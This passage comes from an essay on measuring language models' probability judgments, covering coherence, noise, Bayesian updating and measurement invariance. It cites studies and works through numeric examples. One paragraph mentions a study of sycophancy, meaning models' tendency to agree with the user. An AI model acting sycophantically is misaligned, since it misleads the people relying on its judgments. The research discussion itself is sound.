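Coherence alone doesn't determine the answer. The meteorologist could also keep 0.4 and 0.8 and raise the last number to 0.32, or keep 0.8 and 0.2 and lower the first number to 0.25. Brown and Lindley (1978) point out in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* that there are indefinitely many such adjustments, and that choosing one requires a further judgment about how far to trust each statement. The answer also depends on the scale, since least squares gives 0.330, 0.784 and 0.259 if the errors are equally large in log-odds instead of probabilities.

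Lindley, Tversky and Brown consider log-odds more reasonable, because people judge probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in the middle. Language models seem similar. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that repeated judgments of the same event vary most when their average is in the middle of the scale.

Least squares can also help distinguish incoherent beliefs from noisy answers. In the rain example, the smallest possible sum of squares is 0.0082. Dividing it by the error variance gives a chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom, since there are three statements and two free probabilities. If each statement has a standard error of 0.10, the statistic is 0.8, far below the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the standard error is 0.03, the statistic is 9.1, and noise is no longer a plausible explanation.

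Lindley and colleagues had no good way to determine the standard error for people, because people remember their earlier answers. With a language model, we can determine it by asking in separate conversations and reduce it by averaging over many prompts.

The gain from combining statements depends on how independent their errors are. In another example from the 1978 report, a direct estimate of 0.70 for the probability of an energy crisis and an indirect estimate of 0.65 combine to give 0.67. The combined estimate is three times as precise as a single statement if the errors are independent, but only 1.5 times as precise if they correlate at 0.5. A language model's errors could easily correlate in this way. They may also be systematic, since *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models often break the laws of probability in the same directions as people.

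Coherence also depends on the anchor. Credences of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.32 satisfy the product rule. If the researcher chose the wrong unit and doubled all the log-odds, they would become 0.31, 0.94 and 0.18, and the product of the first two would be 0.29 instead of 0.18. The scores may therefore be incoherent because of the anchor and not the model. But if the factor scores satisfied the product rule for many different sets of propositions, that would support both the choice of anchor and the reading of the factor as a credence.

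The 1978 report also describes an external approach, which doesn't require the speaker to be coherent. An observer treats the speaker's statements as data and updates their own probability of the event. Suppose a meteorologist says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. An observer who knows this should be certain of rain after hearing 0.6, although the internal approach would put the meteorologist's own belief near 0.6. In a less extreme example from the report, the speaker states a probability of 0.67. The internal approach estimates the speaker's belief as 0.66, while the external approach gives the observer a probability of 0.75 for the event. A doctor who only wants to know whether a patient is ill can use a language model's answers this way without deciding whether the model has credences.

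### Doubts about "true" probabilities

Lindley and colleagues put the word "true" in quotation marks and question their own approach. They ask why we should assume that fallible people can also act as a coherent investigator, and why people with access to such an investigator give inconsistent answers in the first place. The judgments about how far to trust each statement must also be coherent. If they aren't, they need reconciling too, and the regress ends only if we assume coherence at some point. Lindley and colleagues reply that a fallible person may be able to detect and correct inconsistencies in a more reflective mood, perhaps with pencil and paper.

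Phillips (1970), in *The 'true probability' problem*, had already rejected the notion altogether. For Phillips, a stated probability is the result of feelings of uncertainty that internal decision processes translate into a number. It can't be wrong, although it can be more or less closely related to features of the task. This view is compatible with a common factor, since the same feeling could influence many answers. But there would be no coherent probability behind the answers for a statistical model to recover. (Whether latent variables in general are real or only useful fictions is also in dispute.)

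*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* adopts a compromise by allowing beliefs that guide action without being fully coherent. In its experiments, the models whose stated probabilities best matched their decisions were not necessarily the most coherent. Incoherence is therefore better evidence that a model has no *credence*, which is a probability by definition, than that it has no beliefs at all. Since human beliefs are incoherent too, it seems reasonable to ask how large the violations of coherence are instead of requiring full coherence.

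### Changes in response to evidence

A credence should also change appropriately when new evidence arrives. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for language models to incorporate evidence. Their measure, the information processing gap, is how far the model's update deviates from the one Bayes' theorem requires. According to Filbry and colleagues, the required update comes from the model's own prior probabilities and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses.

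Some of the methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often gave better task results than exact Bayesian updates. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

An invented example shows how a heuristic can do better. A model gives a patient a 0.20 probability of kidney disease and estimates that a test is positive in 90% of people with the disease and 30% of healthy people. By these figures, a positive test should raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.43, but the model gives 0.60. If the test is really positive in only 15% of healthy people, the correct odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so the model's answer of 0.60 is right.

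In this example, the model's reaction to the test reflects better information about the test than its explicit statement does. A gap between stated numbers therefore doesn't prove the model lacks a credence, because one of the numbers may be a poor indicator. To find out, a researcher would have to measure the prior, both likelihoods and the final probability with several prompts each. Even if the factor scale's unit is unknown, evidence that multiplies the odds by nine should move the factor twice as far as evidence that multiplies them by three.

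Researchers can also run these tests without attributing inner beliefs to the model. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), applies Bayes' theorem to stated probabilities and assumes nothing about internal states.

Filbry and colleagues found that models' updates depended strongly on reasoning. In their ProteinWorld task, the model classifies fictional proteins from experimental results. Models without reasoning were far from the Bayesian answer, but models with reasoning came close to it in the simple version. This shows that the models can calculate, but it is weak evidence about their beliefs, because the prompt supplies all the probabilities. A game of Twenty Questions about animals is a better test of belief, since the likelihoods come from the model's own judgments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's updates in the game were mostly consistent for up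 to ten questions.

A wrong prior counts less against the idea that a model has credences than a wrong update does, since a person can also start with a mistaken opinion and revise it correctly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports that models shown the results of biased coin flips broadly followed Bayes' theorem, and that most of their errors came from poor priors.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a test that needs no likelihoods. Rational agents can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs, because if they could, they should already have moved them. So a regression of belief changes on prior beliefs should have a slope of zero. The study also compares how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the data removed, and concludes that the models overreacted to new data.

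Noise in the measured beliefs can look like overreaction. Suppose a model is perfectly rational, and one prompt measures its prior belief with a reliability of 0.80. Some of the highest readings are high only by chance, so the next reading will tend to be lower. Regressing the change between readings on the first reading then gives a slope of −(1 − 0.80) = −0.20, even though the model updates correctly. Noise also makes beliefs appear to move more than they do. An estimate based on many prompts would reduce both distortions.

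A model's updates can also get worse as a conversation gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' updates and Bayesian ones in repeated games. For beliefs inferred from the network's internal states, the correlation fell to less than half of its initial value by round 10 in simple games and by turn 3 in more complex ones. A factor that responds well to one new fact may therefore respond poorly after several.

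New evidence should also leave unrelated beliefs unchanged. *AGM-Bench* tested how seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, revised their beliefs in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information but often gave up beliefs that it did not affect. The same check would help identify a common factor. If a positive kidney test also made a model more confident that the patient had a broken wrist, the factor would look more like general alarm than a belief about kidneys.

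### The same scale across topics and contexts

To compare a model's belief before and after new evidence, a researcher has to assume that the prompts work the same way both times. In an experiment described earlier, an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia roughly halved a prompt's loading and lowered its intercept. A researcher who assumed constant parameters would have mistaken these changes for a loss of belief. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to a control group of cases would help to separate changes in belief from changes in how the prompts work.

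The prompts therefore need measurement invariance across topics, contexts and stages of a conversation, not only across groups of patients. Without it, two factor scores can't be compared. Suppose a yes-or-no prompt has a loading of 1 for all claims, but an intercept of 0 for medical claims and 1 for political ones. A "Yes" probability of 0.73 then indicates a credence of 0.73 in a medical claim but only 0.50 in a political claim. If the loading for political claims were 0.5 instead of 1, two answers that differed by 1 in log-odds would indicate credences that differed by 1 in log-odds for medical claims and by 2 for political claims.

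Several prompts together can reveal some of these differences. Suppose four prompts have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the model's belief in the political claims is higher by 0.5 on average, the average answers should be higher by 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. If all four averages are higher by 0.50, at least some of the intercepts must differ between the topics.

Other differences can't be detected without an anchor that works for both topics. If the intercepts for the political claims were higher by 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, the answers would look exactly as they would if the model believed those claims more strongly.

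Sühr and colleagues say that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the groups differ in what it measures. For credences, a flawed test would be less troubling, because a few prompts with stable parameters may be enough to compare the topics. If hardly any prompts have the same loading in two topics, there is less reason to think that the factor is the same kind of quantity in both.

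The evidence on this point is mixed. In the sixteen-prompt study, parameters from one domain predicted strong models' decisions in another, so the relation between the models' reports and their decisions must have been fairly stable. But the study would not have detected a bias that raised both reports and decisions in one domain. Bhatt and Ivanova's bias corrections transferred poorly, which suggests that intercepts often change with the material. To claim that a model is more confident about medicine than about politics, researchers should therefore anchor the scale separately in each domain.
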